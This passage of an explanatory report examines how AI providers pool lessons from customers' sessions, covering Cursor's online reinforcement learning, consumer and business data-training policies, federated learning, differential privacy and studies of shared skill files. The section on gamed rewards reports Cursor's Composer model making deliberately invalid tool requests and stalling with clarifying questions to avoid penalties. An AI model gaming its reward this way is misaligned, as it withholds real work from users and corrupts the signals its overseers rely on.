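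If a hospital replaces bank B, the two participants don't compete, so the burden of contributing is only 0.5 for each, mostly from checking that the lesson is safe to release. Each gains 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 by contributing, whatever the other does, so both contribute and each ends up with 3 + 3 − 0.5 = 5.5.

In general, let *b* be what a firm gains from its own contribution, *s* what the other firm gains from it, and *c* the cost. A firm that considers only its own interest contributes when *b* is greater than *c*, but the two firms together gain whenever *b* + *s* is greater than *c*. They lose out through withholding when

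b < c < b + s

With *b* and *s* both at 3, that is any cost between 3 and 6. A payment of more than 1 per contribution would persuade the banks to take part. Rivals do sometimes train a model jointly.

A hospital can use fewer of a bank's lessons than another bank can, so *s* should be smaller in the second example and the 5.5 is too high. That alone wouldn't change bank A's decision, which depends only on *b* and *c*, but a low *b* would. Bank A already has its workaround, so it may gain almost nothing when the provider adds it to the shared model. If *b* were 0.2, a cost of 0.5 would be enough for bank A to withhold the lesson, even though the hospital was no threat.

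Repeated dealings could help the two banks, since each could keep contributing as long as the other did. But neither can see which lessons the other has found, so bank B could contribute a few trivial ones and withhold the rest.

The harm from sharing also depends on the lesson. Bank A would lose almost no advantage if bank B learned about the 10,000-row limit, but might lose a great deal if bank B learned how bank A picks reliable borrowers. Ideally, bank A would share the first kind of lesson and withhold the second, but someone would have to sort them, and a single mistake could expose a client or a real secret. Forbidding all sharing is easier and safer for the bank, so it withholds the harmless lessons too.

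## Routes by which customer experience still reaches other customers

Companies that forbid all sharing still use models that have learned from other people's work. Much of that work comes from individuals, because the no-training clauses in business contracts don't cover personal accounts. The clearest published example is Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI agents. It can release a new model every few hours that has learned from its users' latest sessions.

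### How Cursor turns reactions into rewards

Cursor first did this with Tab, a feature that predicts a programmer's next edit. The programmer presses the Tab key to accept the suggestion, or ignores it. Cursor has many of these reactions to learn from because Tab's model handles over 400 million requests a day, according to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain.

The training method is reinforcement learning, which gives each action a number called a reward and adjusts the weights to make high-reward actions more likely. In a simplified version of Cursor's scheme, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, showing a suggestion earns on average

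0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when *p* is above 25 per cent, so the model learns to show nothing when the chance is lower. Cursor's real reward is more complex and also accounts for the suggestion's size. The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28 per cent higher acceptance rate. If both figures are relative, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and nearly all the improvement came from showing fewer unwanted suggestions.

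The method needs user reactions to the current version of the model, so after each update Cursor has to release the new version and collect fresh reactions. For Tab, one round took 1.5 to 2 hours.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a similar loop for Composer, Cursor's model for longer jobs in which an agent reads files, runs commands and edits code. Software in the editor records how users respond to the agent's work. Cursor collects billions of tokens from these interactions, converts the responses into rewards and uses these to update all of the model's weights. It then tests the new version for regressions and releases it if the results are good. Each round takes about five hours.

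Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 on live users. The agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28 per cent more often, users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and delays fell by 10.3 per cent. Jackson and colleagues don't give the number of users or a margin of error, or say whether the first two changes are relative. At Cursor's volume, even changes this small could well be real. It is harder to tell what the model learned, since all three figures could improve because Composer picked up facts about software or because it became quicker and less annoying.

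A reward records that an edit survived, but not why. If an agent found a clever workaround during a long session, the update would make everything it did in that session slightly more likely, including the useless steps. Jackson and colleagues describe the signal as noisy and say it takes large batches to make progress. The model should therefore learn a lesson that thousands of programmers run into separately, but would probably miss one that a single customer discovered, even though pooling matters most for rare lessons.

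### Two ways the model gamed its rewards

Composer also learned unwanted behavior from the loop. Cursor originally discarded any training example in which the agent made an invalid request to a tool, such as a garbled command to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid requests when it was likely to fail at a task, because a discarded example couldn't earn a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid requests as failures.

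In the second case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it couldn't be penalized for code it hadn't written. Such questions are often the right response to an ambiguous request, but the reward didn't limit them, and without a change Composer would have made far fewer edits. Cursor noticed the trend in its monitoring and changed the reward.

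Both tricks relied on the scoring rule that makes Tab work, in which doing nothing scores zero and is therefore better than a probable loss. With Tab, Cursor wanted the model to make no suggestion in that situation.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live use than in a simulation, because real users want their work done and react badly when it isn't. The second case supports this only partly, since Cursor found the problem by tracking edit rates. Because users share one model, bad behavior reaches all of them within hours, though Cursor can release a fix just as fast.

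### Whose sessions Cursor uses

Cursor doesn't train on the data of users who turn on Privacy Mode. If users turn it off, Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview* allows the company to store and train on their code, prompts and editing actions. Privacy Mode is on by default for teams, according to Cursor's *Privacy and data*, and administrators can prevent members from turning it off.

Lessons therefore pass mostly one way, from customers who share their data to those who don't. A bank with Privacy Mode on can use each new version of Composer but contributes nothing to it. Its programmers benefit from what the model learned about common programming languages from other people's sessions, but those sessions don't cover the bank's internal systems.

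Permission to train can also have consequences that users didn't foresee. Cursor trained a broader model, Grok 4.5, jointly with SpaceXAI, the AI unit of Elon Musk's company SpaceX. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* reports that the training included trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including records of how developers and agents work together. On August 14, Cursor (2026) announced that SpaceX had completed its purchase of the company. A programmer who shared sessions to improve a coding assistant may have helped train a general model for a different owner.

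The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* reports that engineers discovered a potential problem in the weeks before SpaceX introduced a personal agent in August. An investigation doesn't establish that any confidential data reached SpaceX. But customers have to rely on Cursor's filters as well as its promises, because Cursor acknowledges that a copy of its own source code accidentally went into Grok 4.5's training. This gave the model an advantage of unknown size on Cursor's own test.

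Customers also have to rely on their AI vendor's suppliers. In autumn 2026 an attacker obtained an access key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks, a company that ran models for it, and copied session records from a shared storage area. According to Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, the records were mostly from 2025 and came from sessions outside Privacy Mode that Cursor was allowed to train on. A few contained login credentials that Cursor had failed to remove, which the attacker used to get into other systems. The theft exposed the records of fewer than 0.05 per cent of users outside Privacy Mode, but it gives cautious customers a concrete example of what can happen to records kept for training.

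AI tools can collect too much customer data. In July, a researcher found that SpaceXAI's coding assistant, Grok Build, was sending entire code repositories to the company's cloud storage (Axios, *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information*, 2026). SpaceXAI said it would delete the uploaded repositories.

### Personal accounts and business accounts

Anthropic used to train on consumers' conversations only if they had turned that option on. In August 2025 it changed the policy so that it could use the conversations unless the user turned the option off (Wheeler, 2025, *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*). Anthropic presented the change as a choice and gave existing users until October 8 to decide, after which they had to make a selection to continue using Claude (Anthropic, 2025, *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*).

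The policy covers the Free, Pro and Max plans, including programming sessions in Claude Code under those plans. It exempts Claude for Work, the government and education versions, and the API, even when customers use the API through Amazon's or Google's cloud. According to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, the data of a consumer who opts out later remains in models Anthropic has already trained and in training runs that have already begun.

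GitHub likewise exempts Business and Enterprise plans from its new default for Copilot, its coding assistant, which took effect on April 24, 2026. From individual subscribers who haven't opted out, GitHub may collect session data for training, including the suggestions they accept or modify, the code around the cursor, file names, project structure and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. It doesn't train on private code in storage, but any part of that code that Copilot reads while helping its owner counts as session data. GitHub may share the data with Microsoft but not with outside model providers.

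GitHub justified the change with evidence from inside Microsoft. Its first models were trained on public code and hand-written examples. After it added data from Microsoft employees' sessions, it saw "meaningful improvements", including higher acceptance rates in several programming languages. GitHub gives no figures, describes no comparison group and doesn't make clear whose acceptance rates rose. If acceptance rose among outside users too, this would be a rare sign that experience from one large company helps people elsewhere. Using these sessions was also legally easy because Microsoft could agree on behalf of its own staff.

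Whether work is used for training depends mostly on the type of account rather than the content, so work that employees do in personal accounts can end up in training. GitHub partly closes this gap by excluding repositories that belong to enterprise customers. Some employers also restrict the use of personal accounts. Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* forbids staff to use personal Copilot plans on the university's code unless they have turned training off and obtained written approval.

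No major provider seems to publish how much of its AI use is covered by no-training terms. The closest available evidence is CNBC's report that businesses provide most of Anthropic's revenue, which suggests that most of the work people pay Anthropic for is excluded from training by default.

Revenue is a rough guide to experience, though, because free users bring in no money but may still produce a great many sessions. The figure also doesn't separate out consumers who have opted out or businesses that have opted in. It covers only one company, whose sales to businesses are unusually large, and leaves out firms that run open-weight models on their own machines. Even a reliable share of sessions wouldn't show how many closed sessions contain a lesson that nobody has encountered in an open one, which is what matters most for pooling.

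### Discounts in return for data

Some providers have offered businesses free usage or discounts in exchange for their data. In December 2024, OpenAI began giving free tokens to customers who share their traffic, and it later extended the program, according to its *Good News! Extended*. The current terms are in OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs*. Anthropic has a similar program, but it covers only Claude Code sessions, which the company may keep for up to two years. Anthropic's *About the Development Partner Program* mentions no payment, though an earlier version of the program came with a discount, which ended on July 31, 2025. xAI's *Free Credits Program* offered monthly credits, but the offer may have lapsed since xAI became part of SpaceX.

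| Offer | What the customer shares | What the customer gets | Who is excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, traffic | API inputs and outputs | For eligible accounts, up to 1 million free tokens a day on larger models and 10 million on smaller ones | Enterprise and ZDR customers, among others |
| OpenAI, tests | Evaluation data | Up to seven free test runs a week | ZDR customers, among others |
| Anthropic | Claude Code sessions | No payment listed | ZDR customers |
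| xAI | API requests | $150 a month in credits | Teams that have spent less than $5 |

These are small sums for a bank. At Cursor's prices for Grok 4.5, $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, a million tokens a day would be worth between $60 and $180 a month. OpenAI's newer accounts get only a quarter of the full allowance. OpenAI also asks participants not to share confidential or proprietary information, which rules out most of bank A's reconciliation. The offer seems better suited to a small developer testing an app.

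The subsidies that Patel predicted exist, but providers don't yet seem to withhold their best models from customers who refuse to let them train on their data. GitHub promises that people who opt out keep all of Copilot's features, and OpenAI doesn't let its Enterprise customers share their traffic. OpenAI gives customers who do share free tokens only for models up to the GPT-5.6 family, so they get a discount on older models but no special access to the newest. The closest case to withholding is a group of models in Cursor that require data retention and stay off until an administrator approves them. That requirement concerns storage rather than training, as it did with Anthropic's Fable 5.

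Patel was describing a future in which models learn mainly from their work, and prices could be very different then. *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* argues that the provider with the best model would attract the most demanding work, learn the most from it and so extend its lead. A customer that left would lose an agent with months of knowledge about its business, much like losing an experienced employee. Sessions would then be worth far more than $150 a month to the provider, and customers would also lose more by refusing to share them. Patel expects businesses to anticipate this and resist, and today's modest offers are poor evidence of who would win.

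### Counting what customers do

A provider can also study how people use its models without training on what they wrote. Clio, a system Anthropic described in 2024, uses a model to summarise each conversation, groups similar summaries and shows analysts a description of each group. It hides groups below a minimum size so that no description can point to one person or company.

Aggregate usage data shows a provider where demand is. The provider might learn that many customers reconcile payments and that these sessions tend to run long, but the data leaves out most of the detail that would explain why. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, asks customers to share full sessions for this reason. It says anonymous statistics show how people use a feature, "but not how AI behaves on real tasks".

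The minimum group size is a particular problem for pooling because it protects customers by hiding anything that only a few of them have encountered, and that includes rare lessons. A fault that 500 companies had run into could form its own group, provided the summaries recorded what went wrong as well as what the user asked for.

### Practice tasks and paid experts

Once a provider knows where its models fail, it can build tasks that resemble those failures and train on them. Cursor trained Composer 2 mostly this way. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a large set of coding tasks in simulated environments, with a mix of task types that matches the product's most common uses. Only the pattern of use has to come from customers. Cursor improved the later Composer 2.5 partly by generating more complex environments.

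Agents now do much of the work of building training environments. For Grok 4.5, an engineer specified a problem and how to check the solution, and large groups of agents then built, tested and refined the environment. Cursor estimates that some of these environments would have taken hundreds of engineers months to build. A provider that had heard about exports losing rows could use the same process to create an imaginary accounting package with that flaw and reward agents for noticing it.

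One of Cursor's test tasks is close to bank A's problem. An engineer reported that a program kept signalling failure even when a retry had succeeded. The logs were full of irrelevant warnings, and the cause was a bug in one version of esbuild, a widely used tool that converts code from one form to another. Cursor took the task from its own engineers' work, so it needed no customer's permission. It uses the task to measure models, but a training task could contain the same knowledge.

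This route mainly transmits habits, such as counting the rows after an export instead of trusting a success message. A habit may be more useful than the original fix because it works on packages that nobody has examined yet. The details are lost unless someone at the provider knows which package has the limit, what the limit is, and that exporting week by week gets around it.

Providers can also buy experience from people. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain mention that other companies use paid labellers, who judge or write examples for a model to learn from. A provider could hire a retired bank accountant to write a reconciliation exercise with invented figures and a marking scheme. The accountant would know professional standards and the common pitfalls, but would still be bound by any duty of confidence to former employers. People also tend to remember their work as tidier than it was, and they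 may leave out mistakes that agents often make but no accountant would.

### Public code and skill files

Models learn specific fixes from the public internet. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can repair real bugs from public software projects. According to Cursor's report on Composer 2, OpenAI stopped publishing its scores on the test after finding evidence that leading models could reproduce the official repairs from memory. This made the test unreliable as a measure of skill, but it is encouraging for pooling because it means that a repair one programmer published can end up in the weights of models that everyone uses.

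Published experience can reach other customers even before the next training run. Many agents can search the web, so a clear bug report may help another company's agent on the day it appears.

A public skill file is an even more direct route, because its author writes it for agents to follow. One file in Tessl's collection explains which menu to open for Cursor's privacy settings, how an administrator can enforce Privacy Mode, and that the program checks every five minutes whether enforcement is on. SkillsMP, another public collection, has what appears to be the same text. Copying the file passes on the steps unchanged, without training a model.

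Corrections to skill files spread less easily because each copy needs its own update, whereas a provider that changes a shared model corrects it for everyone at once. For example, a diagram in one skill file shows chat requests going to model providers under agreements not to retain them. Cursor's documentation now lists exceptions for models that require retention, so an agent that relied on the diagram alone could give a bank the wrong answer about retention.

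Written steps also can't adapt to the task. *From Memory to Guide* (2026) compares a coding agent that has ordinary skill files with one that receives guidance adjusted as it works. On four long programming tasks, the adjusted guidance raised the share of checks passed from 29.9 to 37.1 per cent. The main agent also used 32 per cent fewer tokens, not counting those used to produce the guidance. The result suggests that experience is useful partly for knowing which advice to apply when, which an agent with a fixed file has to work out for itself.

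### People who move between customers

Part of a consultant's job is to apply lessons from one client to the next. Channel Dive reports that Cognizant, a large consulting firm, has given about 350,000 employees access to Claude and now uses it on projects to modernise customers' software. Anthropic gives its partner firms a starter kit for such projects, and more than 40,000 companies have shown interest in working with Anthropic, according to CRN's *Anthropic Targets Enterprise AI Growth With Services Partner Track, Outcome-Based Incentives*.

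A consultant who has seen the same migration fail at three banks will try something different at the fourth. Confidentiality agreements stop her from taking the first three banks' documents, but they don't usually stop her from using the skill she gained there. She also has a sense of when a lesson applies, which is hard to convey in a skill file.

Employees who change jobs also carry experience to their new employers, within the limits of trade-secret law. SearchInform's *Massive AI Data Leak & Apple Trade Secret Theft* describes Apple's claim that an engineer held 33 meetings with colleagues in his last month before leaving for OPPO, a rival phone maker. OPPO said it had found no evidence linking the allegations to his work there. SearchInform sells leak-prevention software, so it has an interest in such stories. Most people who change jobs take only what they remember.

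Agents may weaken this route. The more work they do unsupervised, the fewer lessons reach people who could later take them elsewhere. An accountant who spent an afternoon hunting for missing rows would remember it for years. If an agent finds the fault, works around it and delivers a correct total, the accountant may never learn that anything was wrong.

### How the workaround could reach bank B

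| Route | What bank B could receive | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Training on live sessions | A slightly stronger tendency to export in smaller batches | Bank A's contract forbids it, and one session counts for little |
| Usage statistics | Nothing directly, though the provider might notice a pattern | Too few customers have met the fault |
| Practice tasks | The habit of counting rows after an export | The provider has to know about this kind of failure |
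| Paid experts | The habit, and perhaps the name of the package | The expert has to have met the fault |
| Public report or skill file | The exact workaround | Bank A has to publish it |
| Consultant or new employee | The workaround and when to use it | The person has to have heard of it |

The best routes for sharing the exact fix depend on a person choosing to pass it on. Someone at bank A could post two sentences on the accounting package's public forum one afternoon, and bank B's agent could find them that night. The main obstacle is that someone at bank A has to read the agent's log and decide that the fix is worth the effort of posting.

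Several routes can also work in sequence. Suppose bank A sends the provider feedback about the lost afternoon, which the provider may freely use. The provider's engineers build a practice task with a faulty export, and the next model, trained on that task, learns to check row counts. No session record leaves bank A, and bank B's agent avoids the mistake without any information about the package. This could take months, and bank B's agent would still have to work out the 10,000-row limit.

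In a less proper version, an employee of bank A pastes the problem into a personal account that allows training. The pasted text might include account holders' names and balances as well as the fault. The provider's filters might catch those details, but bank A would have lost control of them. The model would also be unlikely to learn the fix from a single conversation.

The most complete solution is to fix the problem at its source, which doesn't require a model to learn anything. If bank A reports the fault to the company that makes the accounting package, and the company repairs it, bank B's agent will never lose a row. The hospital's discovery about box 12 is harder to handle this way, because the insurer would have to explain its own form better and may not mind the rejections.

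## Sharing lessons without sharing the records

The methods described so far require either sending the session outside bank A or having a person retell what happened in it. Federated learning requires neither, because each participant trains a copy of the model on its own machines with its own records and sends out only the resulting change to the weights.

### Averaging by share of the data

The standard procedure, federated averaging, runs in rounds. A coordinator sends every participant the same weights *w*. Each participant trains them on its own records and returns the difference between the new weights and the old ones. The coordinator combines these differences, adds the result to *w* and sends out the new version. Yang, Kou and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Agent Optimization*, a framework for agents that learn across organisations, give the combining step in a form equivalent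 to

w_new = w + (n₁/n)Δ₁ + (n₂/n)Δ₂ + … + (n_K/n)Δ_K

where Δₖ is participant *k*'s change, nₖ is its number of examples and *n* is the total for all *K* participants.

Suppose three customers, Ash, Birch and Cedar, have 100, 300 and 600 examples. For one particular weight, Ash's training gives a change of +0.2, Birch's −0.1 and Cedar's +0.05. The joint update is

0.1 × 0.2 + 0.3 × (−0.1) + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.02 − 0.03 + 0.03 = +0.02

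Ash's change is the largest, but Ash has only a tenth of the data. The plain average that Hinton described would give +0.05. Weighting by data makes sense if a customer with more examples has more to teach, which isn't always true of agents.

### What an update gives away

A model update can reveal records that never leave the customer's systems, because it is calculated from them. The simplest kind of model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Training it on one record changes each weight in proportion to the matching input, so the update is a scaled copy of the record. Similarly, if training a language model adjusts the table that represents each word as numbers, the entries that change can show which words the text contained. Mixing many records in one update makes reconstruction harder, but *Federated Agent Optimization* still lists reconstruction as a main risk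 of sharing weight changes.

Secure aggregation hides each participant's update from the coordinator. In a common version, each pair agrees on a secret random number, or mask, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose Ash, Birch and Cedar each multiply their update by their number of examples and get 20, −30 and 30. Ash and Birch share the mask 70, Ash and Cedar share −40, and Birch and Cedar share 15.

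| Customer | True value | Masks | What the coordinator receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 20 | +70 − 40 | 50 |
| Birch | −30 | −70 + 15 | −85 |
| Cedar | 30 | +40 − 15 | 55 |
| Total | 20 | 0 | 20 |

The masks cancel, and dividing 20 by the 1,000 examples gives the same +0.02. Real systems use far larger random numbers and need extra steps in case a participant drops out halfway.

The total is still visible, so if Birch and Cedar shared their values with each other, they could subtract them from the total and recover Ash's. The finished model may also have memorised passages from the records. Because the coordinator can't see Ash's update, it can't check whether the update is faulty or malicious.

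Secure aggregation works best for questions whose answer is a sum. Yang and colleagues suggest it for counting how often a tool succeeds, since the coordinator needs only the total numbers of calls and successes. The hospitals that wondered about box 12 could use the same method. If ten of them each had too few requests to test the rule alone, they could add up their approvals and rejections, with and without box 12, and learn whether the rule holds without showing anyone a patient's file. But somebody has to think of the question first. Simple success counts would have missed bank A's fault, because the accounting package reported every faulty export as a success.

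### Protecting a record or protecting a company

Differential privacy limits what even the total can reveal. The usual method caps the size of each contribution and adds enough random noise to hide any one of them. A training procedure *M* satisfies the definition if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one protected unit, and any set *S* of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

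A small ε means strong protection, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. At ε = 0.1, adding or removing one unit can make any result at most about 10.5 per cent more likely (e^0.1 ≈ 1.105), apart from δ. Repeated training weakens the protection. By the simplest accounting, 20 rounds at ε = 0.1 add up to ε = 2, which can make a result up to about 7.4 times as likely.

The strength of the promise depends on what counts as a unit. If the unit is one record, the guarantee may protect a single payment well and the bank that holds it hardly at all. Lin, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents*, a survey about agents that serve one person, give the general rule that a guarantee of ε becomes *k*ε for a fact that affects *k* records. The same arithmetic applies to a company. With 1,000 records and ε = 0.1 per record, the guarantee for the whole company is

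1,000 × 0.1 = 100

and e^100 is about 2.7 × 10^43. A result that was practically impossible without the company's data could be certain with it, and the guarantee would still hold. The failure allowance grows as well. If δ starts at one in a billion, it passes 1 at about 185 records, after which the formula rules out nothing. None of this means that the model would in fact expose the company's methods. It means that the guarantee offers no assurance that it won't.

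The alternative is to make the whole company the protected unit and add enough noise to hide everything it contributes. This would protect bank A's credit methods, but the noise would also hide the workaround. Suppose that without bank A's data there is a 1 per cent chance that the finished model handles long exports correctly. Ignoring δ, the table shows how far that chance can rise under the guarantee when bank A's data is included.

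| ε per company | Highest chance if one company knows the workaround | Companies that must know it before the chance can reach 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 45 |
| 1 | 2.7% | 5 |
| 5 | No limit | 1 |

At the strictest setting, the model can hardly learn anything that only bank A knows. This is the purpose of the guarantee, which applies equally to a harmless fact about exports and a valuable fact about borrowers. A setting loose enough for the model to learn the first could also allow it to learn the second. Lessons common to many companies can pass safely, but a large company would probably learn those by itself.

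*Federated Agent Optimization* proposes a simpler rule for lessons written as text, which is that a participant shares a lesson only if enough of its own records support it. This helps protect the people in those records. It does little to protect trade secrets, because many records would support a method that bank A uses every day. The rule could also block the workaround if the agent had encountered the fault only once.

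### Ten drug companies train a model together

Competitors have used these methods on a large scale. In the MELLODDY project (2019 to 2022), ten drug companies, including AstraZeneca, Bayer, GSK and Novartis, jointly trained models that use a molecule's structure to predict how it will behave in laboratory tests. Together they had more than 2.6 billion measurements on over 21 million molecules.

The companies shared the part of the network that turns a molecule's structure into generally useful features, and they used secure aggregation to combine their updates to it. Each company kept its molecules and measurements to itself. It also kept the final layers of its network, which make the predictions for its particular tests, so that a rival couldn't learn from them what the company was trying to find.

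Heyndrickx and colleagues reported in 2023 that all ten companies' models improved overall compared with models each company trained alone. The gains were small, a few per cent on the project's main measures, and diminished as more data was added. Models improved most at predicting safety problems and how the body absorbs and removes a drug. Every drug company has to solve those problems, and helping competitors get slightly better at them probably gives away less than revealing which disease target looks promising. The companies therefore had a stronger incentive to cooperate than two banks would have to compare credit judgements.

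A similar collaboration began in 2025 through Apheris, a company that sells software for federated learning. The participants include AbbVie, Johnson & Johnson, Bristol Myers Squibb and Takeda. They are using data that none of them will show the others to adapt OpenFold3, an open model that predicts the structures of proteins and of the molecules bound to them. Their position is closer to that of the two banks, because they start from a general model that already works and want to improve it with their private data.

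Unlike banks, drug companies have records made up of measurements, which they can put into a common format before training. An agent's session, by contrast, is a long mixture of text, commands and errors, and most of it contains nothing useful to learn.

### Exchanging edits to skill files

Agents can also exchange written lessons instead of weight changes. In *FederatedSkill* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2026), each customer's model reads its own session log and proposes files to add, change or delete in its collection of skills. The customer uploads these edits with the task's score and a one-sentence explanation, but keeps the log. A coordinating agent reads everyone's edits, tracks which customer can do which kind of work, and revises each collection separately, because instructions that help one model can confuse another.

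Yang and colleagues tested this with three simulated customers on 20 families of tasks, mostly office work such as auditing a distribution centre or planning production. The baseline was the same agents improving their skill files on their own, a comparison that SkillClaw's test lacked. The success rates below are averaged across the three customers.

| Customers' agents | Learning alone | Exchanging edits |
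|---|---|---|
| Same model, same agent software | 37.4% | 45.8% |
| Different models, same agent software | 36.7% | 42.6% |
| Different models, different agent software | 40.6% | 45.4% |

The paper's headline rise in success of up to 44.4 per cent is in percentage points and comes from one model on one family of tasks, where it solved eight of nine tasks instead of four. The customer's cost per solved task fell by up to 37.5 per cent, the paper's other headline figure, with the same model, and by 11 and 33 per cent with the other two. These savings exclude the cost of running the coordinating agent.

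The logs show how one lesson passed between customers' agents. A planning task gave the opening backlog and the first week's demand as a combined total of 598.24. An agent that had learned alone entered the whole total as backlog and then added the demand again. Its skill file included an instruction to check the total afterwards, but that didn't help. When agents shared lessons, another customer's agent had already met the problem and written a rule to subtract the demand first. The rule originally referred to week 4, which was the first week in that agent's task. Two rounds later, the same agent changed "week 4" to the first period of any task, and the agent that received the revised rule solved the planning task.

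The same route also carried a bad lesson. In a family of data reconciliation tasks, one agent contributed a table of the field names it had seen in retail, university and similar records. On a task about computer hardware, an agent with the table found no matching row, used generic names and failed. A third customer's agent, which had never received the table, read the correct names from the instructions and passed.

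Yang and colleagues measured how much sensitive information leaked, but they don't guarantee privacy. They took 1,123 sensitive items from the logs and found that the edits customers uploaded revealed 57 of them (5.08 per cent), compared with 52 per cent for an ordinary summary. After the coordinating agent merged the edits, only one item remained. They also planted invented names, identity numbers and project codes in other logs, and none got through in 54 checks. However, the tasks contained no real personal data, and anyone could have guessed more than a fifth of the "sensitive" items from the public task description, so the test may not predict what would leak from a bank. The coordinator also sees the edits before merging them, and few banks would accept one in 20 confidential details reaching it from every session.

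### How well the gains hold up elsewhere

*FedSkillGit* provides some evidence of how much participants lose by keeping their records apart. Ten simulated customers improved one shared skill file for answering questions, solving mathematics problems and reading documents. Across nine combinations of task and model, they scored on average 4.3 percentage points higher than customers learning alone. The median result was 0.8 points below what the system achieved with all the data in one place. When lessons fit in a file, customers may therefore get most of the benefit of pooling without sharing their records, at least if they all do the same kind of work.

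FedSkillGit uses one model to clean each edit and another to check it against a list of private values. With cleaning, 81 per cent of edits passed the check at the first attempt, compared with 33 per cent without it. Telling a model to write general lessons is evidently not enough to keep private values out. The check covers only listed values, so it might still pass a note like the hospital's first draft about box 12, which pointed to one patient without naming anyone.

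Other researchers have had less success with these two systems. In *P-FedSkill*, Lin, Ji and Ji (2026) tested both on airline customer-service tasks. With tasks spread evenly over five customers, both systems scored 46.67 per cent, while the same model with no learned skills scored 53.33. All the airline scores are multiples of one fifteenth, so the test probably had 15 tasks, which would make the difference a single task. In their five other tests, FederatedSkill beat the model without skills four times and tied once. In retail with evenly spread tasks, for example, it scored 73.53 per cent against 64.71.

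Yao, Rabbani and colleagues (2026), in *Federation over Text*, found that FederatedSkill did worse than agents working alone on all four of their sets of academic and programming questions. On graduate-level science questions, for example, it scored 49.3 per cent, against 53.5 for agents working alone. These questions come from many fields and rarely repeat a procedure, so a file of procedures helps little. Both groups were presenting rival systems, so they had less reason to get the best results from FederatedSkill.

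In Yao and colleagues' system, agents send short notes on how they reasoned to a server, which condenses them into a small library. The system scored 11.9 points higher on average than isolated agents that learned nothing. A more useful comparison is with agents whose notes were condensed in the same way but kept separate. Against that baseline, sharing raised the success rate from 77.4 to 92.2 per cent on new tasks from the benchmark used to produce the notes. On a different benchmark, sharing raised the score only from 73.7 to 74.7, so nearly all the improvement there came from writing better notes. Yao and colleagues tried to reconstruct the original tasks from the notes and mostly failed, but they offer no formal guarantee of privacy.

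### Learning from new attempts and sharing the weights

Some skills can't be written down in a file, so agents have to share them by exchanging weight changes. In *Fed-SE*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025) put five copies of Llama-2-Chat-7B, a small open model from 2023, in five different simulated environments, including an online shop, a maze and the word game Wordle. In each of 20 rounds, every copy attempted tasks, kept its successful attempts and trained a small set of additional weights on them. A server then averaged these weights across the copies and sent the result back to all five.

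Fed-SE's average success rate was 0.66, about 18 per cent higher than the 0.56 for ordinary federated averaging. But the ordinary version trained only on a fixed set of examples, while Fed-SE kept adding new ones. The comparison therefore shows that practice helps, but gives little evidence about the value of sharing. Chen and colleagues did not test copies that kept practising alone, which they would have needed to measure that value. Their copies that learned alone also used only fixed examples, and scored 0.53.

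Most of the improvement came in the maze, where success rose from 0.28 to 0.80. Success in Wordle stayed at 0.16. In the shop, the shared model scored 0.66, slightly below a copy trained only for shopping, which scored 0.68.

In one of their variations, training on failed attempts as well as successful ones reduced average success from 66.1 to 40.5 per cent, so every customer that pools needs a reliable way to tell whether its agent succeeded. Bank A's package, which reported success after dropping rows, would have supplied bad examples labelled as good. In another variation, weighting each copy by its number of successful attempts, much as federated averaging weights Ash, Birch and Cedar, reduced average success to 59.8 per cent. Under that weighting, easy environments dominate the average because they produce many successes.

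Chen and colleagues assume the system is private but do not measure this. Each participant keeps its own attempts, but the system uses neither differential privacy nor encryption, and they acknowledge that someone might reconstruct data from the updates.

### What *Federated Agent Optimization* leaves open

By October 2026, Yang and colleagues had found no system for sharing text or rules between agents that came with a formal privacy guarantee. Part of the reason is that secure aggregation can add numbers without revealing each one, but a coordinator has to read written procedures to merge them. The coordinator, usually another language model, therefore has access to each customer's contribution in plain text. Making the text more abstract doesn't always help, since an abstract business rule can still be a trade secret.

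Participants also have the same reason as the two banks to withhold lessons. Rewarding useful contributions would counter this, but an agent's success depends on a long series of decisions, so it is hard to tell which borrowed lesson contributed to it.

A customer should also be able to refuse lessons that would make its agents worse. *Federated Agent Optimization* proposes testing each incoming lesson on the customer's own tasks and accepting it only if the measured gain is at least 2*e*, where

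e = √( ((m + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/η)) / 2n )

Here *m* is the number of lessons on offer, *n* is the number of test tasks and η is the accepted risk of ending up worse off. For one lesson and a 5 per cent risk, a gain of 4 percentage points passes only if the customer has at least about 5,500 test tasks. If long exports come up in one task in a thousand, bank A's workaround can raise bank B's success rate by at most 0.1 percentage points, and bank B would need almost nine million test tasks for the workaround to pass.

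The formula is deliberately cautious, and bank B could check this lesson in minutes by exporting 10,001 rows. But a person or agent would have to design a separate test for each lesson. General performance tests will tend to let through common lessons and miss rare ones, much as company-level differential privacy does.

### Whether the contracts allow it

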